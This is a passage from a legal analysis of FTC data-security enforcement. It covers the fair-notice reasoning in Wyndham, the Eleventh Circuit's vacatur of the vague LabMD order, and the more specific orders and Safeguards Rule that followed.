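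The court did not think the case was close on the facts alleged. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points in its network, no encryption for certain customer files and no restrictions on which internet addresses could connect. It also alleged that Wyndham let some users keep the passwords that came with their software. These were allegations that protections were missing, not merely weak, and Wyndham did not respond to that point in its reply brief. It also did not argue that its security would pass a reasonable cost-benefit test.

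The repeated break-ins weakened Wyndham's fair-notice argument. The judges wrote that after the second one, it should have been "painfully clear" to the company that a court could find against it. This reasoning is persuasive for the third attack, but hackers took about four-fifths of the data in the first. To show that Wyndham had fair notice before that attack, the FTC needed warnings from before April 2008.

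One such warning was *Protecting Personal Information: A Guide for Business*, published by the FTC in 2007. It advised companies to consider encrypting sensitive data, install security updates, use firewalls and plan for a breach. It also cautioned that hackers first try a program's default password, a risk that applied to using "micros" as the password for a Micros system. The guide did not say that Section 5 required any of these measures. The judges agreed with Wyndham that the guide alone could not have provided ascertainable certainty, but thought it could have helped the company see that its practices might fail under Section 5.

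The other warning came from the FTC's earlier complaints against companies for unfair data security. The agency had issued four or five before the first attack (the date of one is unclear). The judges compared Wyndham with CardSystems, a payment processor whose stored card data hackers had stolen in 2004 and 2005.

| What the FTC alleged against CardSystems | What it alleged against Wyndham |
|---|---|
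| Stored personal information in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card details as readable text |
| Did not check for commonly known attacks or use simple, cheap defences | Did not look for software from an earlier attack, which hackers then used again |
| Did not use strong passwords | Allowed default and easily guessed passwords |
| Did not use readily available measures to limit access between its computers and from the internet | Did not use readily available measures, such as firewalls, to separate the hotels, its network and the internet |
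| Did not do enough to detect intruders or investigate | Did not take reasonable measures to detect intruders or investigate |

Most of the matches between CardSystems' failures and Wyndham's are close, but the second is not. CardSystems had neglected well-known attacks on web applications, while Wyndham had failed to clean up after an earlier intrusion. The second match also could not have given Wyndham notice of liability for the first attack, because there was no earlier intrusion to clean up after.

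Wyndham also objected that the FTC's complaints listed failures "taken together" without showing which ones broke the law. The judges replied that the FTC had accused Wyndham of nearly everything on the CardSystems list, so Wyndham did not need to know which items had been decisive. A company with only two or three of the failures would still have to guess whether it was breaking the law.

### Two concessions in the footnotes

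The judges relied on the FTC's complaints, not its consent orders. In a footnote, they agreed with Wyndham that the orders "were of little use to it" in understanding what Section 5 required, because a company that signs one admits no liability and the terms concern its future conduct. A complaint at least describes what the FTC thinks a company did wrong, and the commissioners must vote to issue it.

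In another footnote, the judges recognized that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When they asked at oral argument how a company would have known to do so, the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency is doing, but could not give an example of the FTC telling the public to consult the complaints. Some lawyers were reading them, since Laflamme and her colleagues had drawn lessons for companies from the Lilly case in 2002. The judges did not have to decide whether Wyndham should have known to read the complaints, because it did not seem to claim that it had been unaware of them. It argued only that they did not make clear what the law required. A smaller company that had never heard of the complaints would have a better argument.

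Solove welcomed the decision as similar to the view he shares with Hartzog, that the FTC's complaints and consent orders work as a kind of common law. The decision only partly supports that view. The judges treated the complaints as useful warnings, but their footnote on consent orders goes against him, and they did not treat either complaints or consent orders as precedent.

### The critics and the replies

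Wyndham's supporters' main objection was that the FTC had never written a rule. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, argued that no business could know beforehand what the agency would consider unreasonable (WLF, *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC*). *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection* (Hartzog and Solove, 2014), written before the appeal, cites other critics. Michael Scott thought the FTC's complaints were "seemingly filed at random". Berin Szoka and Geoffrey Manne called them "a series of unadjudicated assertions". Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick asked how a company could know what to do, especially when its liability usually arises from someone else's wrongdoing.

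Hartzog and Solove reply that a checklist would not work, because data security changes too fast and depends too much on the company. They say the FTC instead follows standards the industry has already developed, and that its complaints together show which practices it considers inadequate. They also point to negligence law, in which juries hold companies liable for careless conduct that no statute describes. Commissioner Joshua Wright had made this comparison for a unanimous FTC in the LabMD case, adding that a negligence verdict can bring punitive damages.

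The comparison with negligence shows that the Constitution does not require a written rule for every safeguard, but not that the FTC's settlements are a good substitute for one. Semendyai (2016), in *Due Process and the FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection*, accepts the comparison but says the settlements cannot give fair notice, because the FTC can depart from them whenever it likes and a complaint needs only enough facts to make a claim plausible. Semendyai argues that the reasonableness standard itself gives notice, because a company can ask a security expert what good practice in its industry requires, much as a doctor can know the professional standard without a statute. Experts can also testify about that practice if the FTC sues.

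Semendyai also argues that the Third Circuit's discussion of the complaints was dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. This seems at least nearly right. The judges had already said that the question was what the statute meant, not how the FTC read it, and they cited the guide and the complaints as reinforcing their conclusion. If so, a company could have fair notice from the statute and its own conduct even if the FTC had never sued anyone for the same thing. BJ's would have had trouble raising the defence even though it had no earlier unfairness case to read. The same reasoning would help a state bringing the first case under a frontier AI law, although a new industry may have little settled practice for an expert to describe.

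Critics also say the FTC judges companies in hindsight, waiting for a breach and then naming the safeguards the company should have had. This complaint fits Wyndham poorly, because the FTC had warned about default passwords and missing firewalls before the first attack, and anyone investigating that attack should have checked for what the hackers left behind.

The fair-notice objection is stronger for a company with an old firewall and mediocre passwords. The Third Circuit distinguished weak controls from missing ones, but its test probably does not protect a company with weak controls either, because that company can foresee that a court *could* rule against it. Its real defence is to argue on the merits that better security would have cost more than the harm it prevented. To make that argument, it must be willing to go to trial, which Wyndham did not reach in three and a half years of litigation.

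The judges took a lenient approach but noted that courts may require more notice under a civil statute if its penalties are close to criminal ones. Neither side had explained what Wyndham stood to pay. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, so a company facing one has more reason to argue that it was owed more notice.

### After Loper Bright

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means and cannot accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. They can still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive.

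*Loper Bright* removes much of the basis for the stricter notice test, "ascertainable certainty." The Third Circuit tied that test to judicial deference, which courts no longer owe agencies on most questions of statutory meaning. Wyndham had to argue that the FTC's reading of Section 5 did not bind the judges, but a company today can usually assume this. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, that company would then get only the ordinary notice that Wyndham got, so the end of *Chevron* may have deprived companies of a good fair-notice argument. The Supreme Court did not rule on fair notice in *Loper Bright*, so later courts could still separate that question from deference.

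The stricter test could also survive where Congress has deliberately given an agency discretion. The justices accepted that Congress sometimes does this, and mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that can leave an agency flexibility. The FTC could argue that "unfair" is similar, since Congress chose in 1914 to let the Commission develop its meaning. If a court then deferred to the FTC's choices, the company could answer that it had been entitled to know them with ascertainable certainty. The FTC might therefore do better not to ask for deference.

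*Loper Bright* also left in place a narrower doctrine under which courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation. The doctrine matters little in most Section 5 data-security cases, because the FTC has no general data-security regulation to interpret. State courts follow their own rules on deference.

### The settlement

On 9 December 2015, less than four months after the appeal, the FTC announced that Wyndham had agreed to settle. The company accepted a twenty-year court order requiring a security program for cardholder data and a yearly audit under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the card industry's detailed requirements for businesses that take cards. The auditor must also certify that Wyndham treats its hotels' networks as "untrusted", which addresses the route the hackers had used. After any breach affecting more than 10,000 card numbers,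 Wyndham must obtain an assessment within 180 days and send it to the FTC within ten days of receiving it, according to Inside Privacy's *Wyndham Settles FTC Charges*.

The most important difference from the earlier orders is a safe harbour. If the auditor certifies that Wyndham fully meets the standard and the other conditions, the company counts as complying with the security-program requirement for up to a year. It loses this protection if it misleads the auditor, and any practice it changes significantly needs a new certification to stay protected. Wyndham could check its systems against a published standard, whereas the BJ's order left room for argument about what was reasonable.

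Wyndham also got milder terms than most companies that settle. According to Ropes & Gray's *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), Wyndham paid no money, and the order covers only card data, not all personal information. The order does not restrict what the company may say about its security, despite the deception charge, or make Wyndham responsible for security at the independent hotels. Ropes & Gray adds that card companies already required large merchants to have such a program and audit, so this part of the order added nothing new for a business like Wyndham.

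Other companies could not safely rely on the law firm's reading of the safe harbour as, in effect, a statement by the FTC that any company meeting the same conditions has reasonable security for card data. The firm represented Wyndham and had every reason to present the settlement as a success. The order binds the FTC only in its dealings with Wyndham and its affiliates, and the safe harbour protects Wyndham only from a claim that it breached the order's security-program requirement. Still, the FTC had accepted a written industry standard as a measure of compliance, after telling the courts that data security changed too much for it to write rules. It could do this because the card industry had already written the standard and auditors could check it.

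## LabMD v. FTC: an order to be reasonable is struck down

LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients for cancer, fought the FTC further than Wyndham did. It went through a full trial inside the agency, lost before the commissioners, and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which threw out the FTC's order in June 2018. The judges ruled that the order was too vague for a court to enforce. It required a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, and the FTC had used almost the same wording in its settlements since BJ's. The judges did not decide whether LabMD's security had been unfair.

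### The file on LimeWire

LabMD tested samples for doctors from 2001 until early 2014 and collected records on more than 750,000 patients. In about 2005, LimeWire, a program for sharing music and video, was installed on its billing manager's computer. The Eleventh Circuit assumed she had installed it herself, against company policy. Users chose a folder to share, and anyone on the network could browse that folder and copy its contents. Two to five million people were on the network at any given time.

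The billing manager had shared her whole "My Documents" folder. Most of its 950 files were songs and videos, but from July 2007 to May 2008 it also held a 1,718-page insurance report on about 9,300 patients. The report listed their names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and codes for their laboratory tests, including tests for HIV and prostate cancer.

In February 2008 an analyst at Tiversa, a data-security company, found and copied the report. Tiversa contacted LabMD in May and spent two months trying to sell the company its help, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the report and downloading it. The administrative law judge who later heard the case described this claim as part of Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD removed LimeWire and turned Tiversa down.

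The FTC got the file in 2009 from the Privacy Institute, an entity Tiversa created to receive the FTC's formal demand for information about companies' security. Tiversa was discussing its own sale and did not want the demand addressed to it. LabMD later argued that this arrangement tainted the FTC's whole case. The commissioners replied that LabMD itself had made the file freely available, and that nothing showed Tiversa was working for the FTC when it took the copy.

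In August 2013 the FTC issued a complaint listing seven failures that "taken together" amounted to unreasonable security. Among other things, LabMD had not trained its employees, tested its network for weaknesses, kept its operating systems up to date or stopped people from installing software they did not need. LabMD asked federal courts to halt the case, but in 2015 the Eleventh Circuit told it to wait until the agency had finished.

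### Was anyone likely to be hurt?

The administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed the complaint in November 2015 without deciding whether LabMD's security was reasonable. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and Chappell found that the FTC's lawyers had proved neither. They had not identified any patient who had been harmed, and the only parties shown to have had the file were Tiversa, the FTC and an academic researcher. Chappell read "likely" as "probable" and found that the lawyers had proved at best a "possibility" of harm. He also rejected their broader theory that every patient in LabMD's records was likely to be injured because the company's network was at risk of a future breach.

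*FTC v. LabMD*, a post on DataBreaches.Net, suggested that Chappell might have set the bar too high, but questioned whether exposing a file for two minutes would be "likely" to injure anyone. It also faulted the FTC for not checking Tiversa's claims independently.

The commissioners unanimously reversed Chappell in July 2016. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Ramirez (2016) found substantial injury on two grounds. She held that disclosing medical information is an injury even if no one loses money or falls ill. She also held that leaving the report on the network was likely to cause injury, because "likely" covers any significant risk and a small chance of very serious harm can be enough. She relied on the tractor case, in which the Commission had found it unfair to stay silent about a rare but deadly hazard.

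An expert witness for the FTC testified that even if each user had only a one-in-a-million chance of downloading the file, the network had so many users that it would be downloaded many times over weeks or months. With two to five million users, one such chance each would give an average of two to five downloads. But the one-in-a-million figure was an illustration, and nobody had measured the real chance. LabMD had searched the network for other copies and found none. Ramirez answered that a thief might have kept the file without sharing it.

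Ramirez was more convincing about why no victims had been identified. LabMD had never told the 9,300 patients about the exposure, so they had no reason to connect a later fraud with the laboratory, and the lack of complaints proved very little. Treating it as evidence of safety would reward LabMD for keeping quiet. She insisted that the Commission should judge the risk as it stood during the exposure, whatever happened afterwards.

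Her argument that disclosure alone is an injury is weaker on these facts. She pointed to health-privacy statutes and to the tort of publicizing private life, which let people sue even if they have lost no money. But that tort concerns details spread "before the public gaze", and the only known readers of this file were a security company, a researcher and a government agency.

When it had to hold a trial in LabMD, the FTC also produced specific evidence of what safeguards cost. In BJ's and CardSystems, the agency had called safeguards cheap or readily available without giving a price. Ramirez could cite free intrusion-detection software available since 1998 and a set of nine network tests that cost LabMD $450 in 2010. LabMD could have kept LimeWire off the billing manager's computer at no cost by giving her an ordinary Windows account. LabMD did not dispute the cost evidence.

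In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order in November 2016 while it considered LabMD's appeal. The judges doubted both of Ramirez's findings on injury. According to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD*, they thought it "not clear" that the statute reaches intangible harms like these, and they found it unreasonable to equate "likely" with "significant risk". JD Supra's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC* also reports that they would not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood".

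These views were preliminary. To get the suspension, LabMD only had to raise a serious legal question and show that other considerations favoured waiting, which was easy for a company that had closed and had almost no assets. When the court decided the appeal nineteen months later, it did not return to the question of injury, so it has never ruled on whether exposing medical records is unfair when nobody can prove misuse.

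### What the court assumed and what it decided

The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's failure to run a reasonable security program was an unfair practice, and decided only whether the FTC's order was enforceable. The case is not a ruling on whether negligent security is unfair, so neither the FTC nor companies can cite it as one. The decision did not affect the Third Circuit's ruling in Wyndham that the FTC has authority over data security.

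Before making this assumption, the judges said that an unfair practice must both cause substantial injury and violate a standard already established in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. They took this from the FTC's 1980 letter, which said that public policies the agency relies on should be "clear and well-established". The commissioners had not named a source for the standard they applied to LabMD, but the judges thought it was plainly the law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. On this view, LabMD had carelessly invaded its patients' privacy.

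This requirement is hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress wrote in 1994 that the FTC "may consider" established public policies as evidence but may not make them the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The requirement makes the FTC prove something the statute only allows it to consider. The judges addressed this in a footnote, calling the sentence on primary basis ambiguous. Their view did not affect the result, because they assumed that negligence met the requirement. Other courts could therefore reasonably treat their view as not binding.

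If a court adopted the requirement, the FTC could usually meet it in a case about careless security, because negligence covers carelessness in general. Cases without a known victim would be harder, because the definition of negligence that the judges quoted requires an actual invasion of someone's interest, while Congress allowed the FTC to act on injury that is only likely. If a company's files had been exposed but nobody was known to have opened them, the company could argue that it had not yet been negligent towards anyone.

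### Measures x, y and z

Much like BJ's settlement, the order mainly required a "comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate" to the company and its data. The judges found the steps listed under this requirement, such as assessing risks and supervising contractors, just as vague.

LabMD faced penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day, so a single missing safeguard could have cost it about $15.1 million in a year. The judges quoted *Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 decision in which the Supreme Court said that such severe penalties make it necessary for orders to be clear from the outset. They added that punishing a company under an imprecise order may deny it due process. Wyndham's complaint was instead about whether the statute itself gave fair notice.

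To test the order, the Eleventh Circuit imagined that a federal court had issued it as an injunction and that the FTC wanted LabMD held in contempt, meaning punished for disobeying the court. In this hypothetical, the FTC claims that LabMD's program is not reasonably designed because it lacks a measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The judge checks the order, but it does not mention x or explain how to decide what is reasonable. In contempt proceedings, the FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases. The Eleventh Circuit concluded that the FTC could not meet that burden.

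Regular password changes are a realistic example of x. The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD still listed them among the common security measures the company had failed to require, but by 2016, the year of the order, the FTC had turned against them. If the FTC had accused LabMD in 2017 of violating the order because its employees kept the same passwords, both experts could have quoted the agency in support.

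If the trial judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the judges reasoned, he would be adding a term to the injunction at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed its existing terms. The FTC can ask a court to change an injunction, but it has to do so openly and give the company a chance to respond. If LabMD then adopted x and the FTC still thought the program fell short, the FTC could return to court and ask for y, and later for z. The trial judge would soon be deciding how the laboratory runs its computers. The Eleventh Circuit compared the FTC to LabMD's chief executive and the court to its operating officer, and said that Congress could not have envisioned such a scheme.

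All of this came from a minor part of the appeal. According to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018), the two sides used only six pages of their briefs, combined, to argue whether the order was too vague.

### Why negligence law can use the same word

One objection is that courts decide what is reasonable every day. In a malpractice trial, one surgeon testifies that a competent doctor would have ordered a scan, another disagrees, and the jury decides whom to believe. Jurors can do this even though the law of negligence never mentions scans, because they can weigh the reasons each expert gives. Those reasons can differ greatly in quality even when the experts are equally qualified.

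The judges also made the problem harder by choosing a disputed measure. The commissioners had found, for example, that at least six LabMD employees used "labmd" as their password. If LabMD had still allowed this a year after the order, it would have had trouble finding an expert to defend the practice. Ramirez had considered whether the order was clear and thought it was, given her account of LabMD's failures and the published guidance from health regulators and technical bodies. The Third Circuit had said in Wyndham that companies are not entitled to a law without close calls. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order against LabMD because of the close calls, although a court could have enforced it in plain cases.

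Still, there is a good reason to require an order to be more specific than negligence law. A negligence jury decides after somebody has been hurt, so it knows what went wrong and can ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented it. It also usually makes the defendant pay for the resulting harm. LabMD could have owed $41,484 a day for lacking measure x even if nobody ever tried to steal its files. Because the fine would punish disobedience, LabMD had to be able to tell what the order required.

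LabMD also learned very little from the order. Suppose a judge orders a driver who caused an accident to "drive reasonably" for twenty years, with a large fine for each day he fails. He already had that duty, and the order doesn't help him judge how fast to take a wet corner, but he now faces the fine. An order should specify what a company must change before the company risks penalties, but this one left most of that for LabMD to work out. The Eleventh Circuit was right on this point, and the FTC could have avoided the problem by ordering LabMD to correct the specific failures the agency had just spent three years proving.

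The court's reasoning is shakier on the burden of proof. Contempt is for violations of a court's injunction, but the FTC had issued this order itself and would have enforced it by suing for penalties. The judges used a contempt hearing as their example "for ease of discussion" and said the standards were essentially the same in a penalty suit, but both cases they cited for the "clear and convincing" burden were about contempt. If the FTC only had to show in a penalty suit that a violation was more likely than not, a trial judge could choose the more persuasive expert, as juries do. The order would still have been unfairly vague for a company facing penalties, but it would not follow that the FTC could never prove a violation.

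The hypothetical also leaves out the outside assessor. Like BJ's, LabMD had to have an independent professional certify its program every two years. The trial judge would therefore have had a third opinion, although the FTC's order did not make it final. Wyndham's settlement came close to making the assessor's opinion final, because its safe harbour let an auditor's certificate count as compliance with the main requirement. A judge could enforce that settlement by checking the certificate, without choosing between two experts on what was reasonable.

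The Eleventh Circuit suggested an order it would have accepted. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, the judges wrote, it could have ordered LabMD to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs", a passage Alston & Bird (2018) also highlighted. Such an order would have been much clearer and, on Ramirez's evidence, cheap to obey. But it would have dealt only with the LimeWire accident and left the weak passwords and old operating systems alone. In a passage that Ramirez quoted but the Eleventh Circuit did not, *Colgate-Palmolive*, the same decision that calls for clear orders, also says that the FTC need not limit itself to banning a practice in the exact form it took before.

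The Eleventh Circuit vacated the whole order, including parts that were much more specific. One part gave LabMD sixty days to notify the affected patients by first-class mail and listed what the letters must contain, including a toll-free number that had to stay open for ninety days. A trial judge could have determined without an expert whether LabMD had sent the letters, but the court never discussed this requirement separately. LabMD acknowledged that health-privacy law requires such notices, but only for disclosures since 2010, and it had taken the file off the network in 2008.

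### How far the decision reaches

The Eleventh Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Courts elsewhere, and state courts applying their own consumer-protection laws, can follow its reasoning but do not have to. The LabMD decision still matters beyond those states, because the FTC Act lets a company challenge an order in any circuit where it does business. A national company that loses before the Commission can therefore often take its case to the Eleventh Circuit.

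The FTC imposed its order on LabMD after a trial, which it has rarely done in data-security cases. BJ's and the others had agreed to their orders and given up their right to court review, so they could not use LabMD's victory to escape them. But agreeing to an order does not make it clearer. If the FTC sought penalties from BJ's for having a program that was not "reasonably designed", the two experts would still disagree, and the order would still provide no way to decide between them. The Eleventh Circuit did not have to consider that question. BJ's would have a respectable argument that its order was too vague to enforce, though the FTC could answer that a company which accepts vague terms to avoid a trial should not complain about them later.

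The decision probably mattered more to companies that had not yet settled. Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki (2018), in *The Eleventh Circuit Limits the FTC's Authority to Challenge Practices as "Unfair"*, argued that it significantly limited the agency's freedom to settle unfairness cases as well as to prosecute them. This seems right, because a company has less reason to sign the FTC's standard terms if it knows a court might strike them down. The FTC soon began to write more detailed orders. However, the article's title goes too far, because the court assumed that LabMD's practices were unfair and limited only the order. Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority* makes that distinction and notes that the judges did not decide the question of substantial injury.

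Some commentators on the case had taken part in it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* describes LabMD as having had no formal notice of the standards it allegedly broke, but the Chamber had filed a brief in the appeal arguing that the FTC had no authority to set general data-security policy. TechFreedom, another critic of the agency, had filed a brief supporting LabMD before the commissioners. The Washington Legal Foundation, which published the article by Royall and colleagues, had supported Wyndham against the FTC. Their involvement does not make their criticism of the order wrong, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed with much of it, but the court did not decide the Chamber's argument about the FTC's authority.

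## FTC orders after LabMD

The FTC began rethinking its standard order within months of losing to LabMD. It held a public hearing in December 2018, and in March 2019 the commissioners announced "new requirements" and said they expected to refine them further, according to Mondaq's *FTC Summarizes a Year of Change in Its Data Security Orders*. The agency announced seven orders of the new kind that year, against companies ranging from the credit bureau Equifax to i-Dressup, which ran online games for children.

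In a January 2020 post for the FTC, Andrew Smith, then director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave the LabMD decision as one reason for changes to the agency's data-security orders. The new orders still required a comprehensive security program, but they added specific safeguards aimed at the failures alleged in each complaint. They also required more evidence from outside assessors and made senior executives answer for compliance. Smith said the added detail would make the FTC's expectations clearer and its orders easier to enforce.

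### DealerBuilt's order beside LabMD's

LightYear Dealer Technologies, an Iowa company known as DealerBuilt, sold software to car dealers and held their customers' data. The FTC (2019) alleged that a hacker got into DealerBuilt's backup database in late October 2016 and reached unencrypted personal information, including Social Security numbers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) reported that the FTC charged DealerBuilt with unfairness and with breaking the Safeguards Rule for financial institutions. DealerBuilt settled without admitting the allegations.

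The table compares the terms of the FTC's order in *LightYear Dealer Technologies, LLC* with those of the LabMD order, which the Eleventh Circuit printed as an appendix to its opinion.

| Subject | LabMD, 2016 | DealerBuilt, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Maintain a program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | Do not collect, store or share personal information without a program that "protects" it |
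| Encryption | Not mentioned | All Social Security numbers and financial account information on its networks |
| Access to databases | Not mentioned | Approved internet addresses only, authentication, and no more access than an employee's job needs |
| Training | A topic to consider when assessing risks | Every employee, every year |
| Testing | "Regular testing or monitoring" | Vulnerability tests every four months and a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year |
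| Outside assessor | Must hold a listed certification, or have FTC approval | Must have FTC approval in every case |
| Assessor's report | Certifies "reasonable assurance" of security | Identifies weaknesses and the evidence examined, and cannot rely only on what managers say |
| Senior management | No yearly certification | A senior manager certifies compliance to the FTC every year |

The Eleventh Circuit had complained that LabMD's order contained "no prohibitions", and the FTC worded DealerBuilt's main duty as a prohibition. The change is mostly one of form, because a company that stores dealers' records for a living can't stop storing them and so needs the program under either wording.

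The named controls and test dates matter more because a judge could check them without choosing between two experts on what was reasonable. Suppose the FTC sued DealerBuilt for penalties, and x, the missing safeguard in the Eleventh Circuit's hypothetical, was encryption of Social Security numbers. The judge could read the order and look at the database. If x was a vulnerability test, she could check whether anyone had run one in the past four months.

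A judge enforcing the DealerBuilt order would probably face the problem the Eleventh Circuit described in LabMD if the FTC claimed that the company should have used multifactor authentication. The order requires "authentication" for databases, which an ordinary password arguably satisfies. The FTC would have to rely on the company's general duty to maintain safeguards that "control for" the risks the company has identified, and experts could disagree about whether passwords do that.

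Even when an order names a control, people can still disagree about what satisfies it. DealerBuilt's order requires encryption but does not say what kind. According to the R Street Institute's *The Quest for “Reasonable Security” Part 3*, the FTC faulted the alcohol-delivery company Drizly even though it had scrambled its customers' stored passwords, because the method it used, MD5, was "cryptographically broken".

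The FTC (2016) also pointed out an advantage of the old wording when it imposed the order on LabMD. The laboratory had stopped testing samples and kept its records on a computer that was switched off and disconnected from the internet. A reasonable program for that computer would cost much less than one for a working laboratory, and the requirement would adjust without an amendment to the order if LabMD reopened. DealerBuilt's order is less flexible because the company must run a penetration test every year, whatever the state of its business. At the maximum penalty in force in 2018, a test thirty days late could cost up to about $1.2 million.

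### What the critics said

The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in *FTC Data Settlement with Software Firm Goes Further than Ever Before* (2019) that the settlement demanded more than any earlier data-security settlement. Other lawyers, including Meal, Visser and colleagues in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (2020), thought the FTC had missed the main problem.

Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, accepted that the lists of controls were helpful but made two objections to the orders. First, the FTC still did not explain why a company's old practices had been unreasonable, so other companies could not tell whether their own were reasonable. Second, the lists were only minimums, so a company could do everything on its list, suffer a breach, and still have the FTC argue that its program was inadequate.

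Sperry is right that the DealerBuilt order sets minimums. The company must have a program that "protects" personal information, and it must take the listed steps "at a minimum". Read literally, this duty is stricter than LabMD's, because a successful theft would suggest that the program had not protected the data. A judge would probably hesitate to read it that way, but the order doesn't define how much protection is enough. Wyndham's 2015 settlement dealt with this by letting an auditor's certificate count as compliance, a safe harbour that the FTC did not give DealerBuilt.

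The objection is less damaging in practice, because the FTC can choose which clause to enforce. If DealerBuilt skips its annual training, the FTC can sue over that failure without invoking the general duty. The FTC would have more trouble if a company appealed a litigated order of this kind, since the Eleventh Circuit threw out even the clear parts of LabMD's order.

Sperry also thought that companies would keep settling, however the orders were worded. He cited former commissioner Joshua Wright, who reported in 2013 that for nearly twenty years the Commission had sided with its own staff in every case appealed to it. A company that expects to lose inside the agency, and to pay for years of litigation before reaching a court, has good reason to settle. Sperry was not neutral, since his organization had filed a brief in the LabMD appeal, but the new orders did not change this incentive. The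 companies under those orders had also given up judicial review when they settled, so the appeals courts did not rule on whether the new wording was specific enough.

### The Safeguards Rule becomes specific

DealerBuilt's order also permanently prohibits the company from violating the Safeguards Rule. In 2019 that rule still required safeguards "appropriate" to a company's size, activities and data, much the same wording that the Eleventh Circuit had found too vague in LabMD's order. The FTC had removed this general standard from another clause of DealerBuilt's order, but the Safeguards Rule clause still imposed it.

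The FTC amended the rule in October 2021, by three votes to two. The rule covers businesses such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans, but not banks. Congress had told the FTC to write it under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so the agency could use the ordinary procedure of proposal and comment instead of the slow Magnuson-Moss process. Most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023. A covered company must now:

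- encrypt customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
- use multifactor authentication for anyone who logs in to its information systems;
- monitor its systems continuously, or else run a penetration test every year and vulnerability scans every six months;
- delete customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate need to keep it;
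- appoint a "Qualified Individual" to run the security program and report to the board in writing at least once a year.

Many of these requirements had appeared in settlements, and the trade association CDIA had read Smith's 2020 post as a sign of where the revised rule was likely to go. But the FTC had proposed the amendment in March 2019, three months before it announced the DealerBuilt settlement, and had also borrowed heavily from New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers. Later orders moved in the same direction. According to an FTC staff post, the settlements with Drizly and the education company Chegg included phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, and limits on employees' access appear both in settlements and in the Safeguards Rule.

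The amended rule settles the dispute over multifactor authentication that DealerBuilt's order left open. It also lets a company use an equivalent control if its Qualified Individual approves it in writing, so companies can replace a requirement that becomes outdated, as regular password changes did, without waiting for the FTC to amend the rule again. The two dissenting commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, still thought the rule too prescriptive. Their objection had merit for small firms, and the FTC exempted companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several requirements, including the tests and the written report to the board.

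A company can read this rule before anything goes wrong, which it could not do with the standard in BJ's. But the rule applies only to financial institutions, and a first violation still carries no civil penalty. In 2022 the FTC asked whether it should write general data-security rules that would cover other companies, and whether encryption was necessary for reasonable security. That inquiry had not produced a rule when the R Street Institute reviewed it.

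Some states also use precise rules to give companies a sure way of meeting a general duty. Sperry found that the FTC's orders lacked this. New York's SHIELD Act requires "reasonable safeguards" from businesses holding New Yorkers' private information, but treats a business that already complies with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security rules as meeting that duty, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. California's law on internet-connected devices accepts a unique password for each device as a reasonable security feature.

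### Penalties for breaking an order

In three well-known cases, companies paid large sums over alleged breaches of earlier FTC orders, and all three settled.

LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, paid $100 million in December 2015. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2014 the company had failed to maintain the comprehensive security program required by a 2010 court order, and that it had made false claims in its advertising. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, pointing out that outside assessors had certified LifeLock under the card industry's standard. The majority answered that certification alone did not prove that security was reasonable. About a week earlier, the FTC had let Wyndham rely on a certificate under the same standard, though with extra conditions.

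This is close to the Eleventh Circuit's hypothetical, with commissioners in place of the two experts. LifeLock's payment shows that a vague order can cost a company a lot of money even if a court might have refused to enforce it, but it doesn't show that the FTC would have won.

The other two cases relied more on bans on misrepresentation, which a judge can easily enforce without deciding how much security was enough. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, mainly over claims that it had misled users about their control of their data, which its 2012 order forbade. The FTC also alleged that Facebook's privacy program was inadequate. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 because it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then used them to target advertising. Its 2011 order had barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information.

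The penalties are ambiguous evidence of whether orders work. They give companies under an order a strong reason to obey it, but each penalty followed years in which, according to the FTC, the order had not stopped the conduct. They also provide no information about the companies that complied, or about those whose violations the FTC never found.

### Outside assessors and senior managers

The FTC relies on outside assessors to find violations between lawsuits. Facebook's assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, but the FTC later alleged violations during that period. In a 2018 study of the privacy assessments that FTC orders require, the lawyer Megan Gray argued that they were much weaker than audits because assessors could rely on what a company's managers told them.

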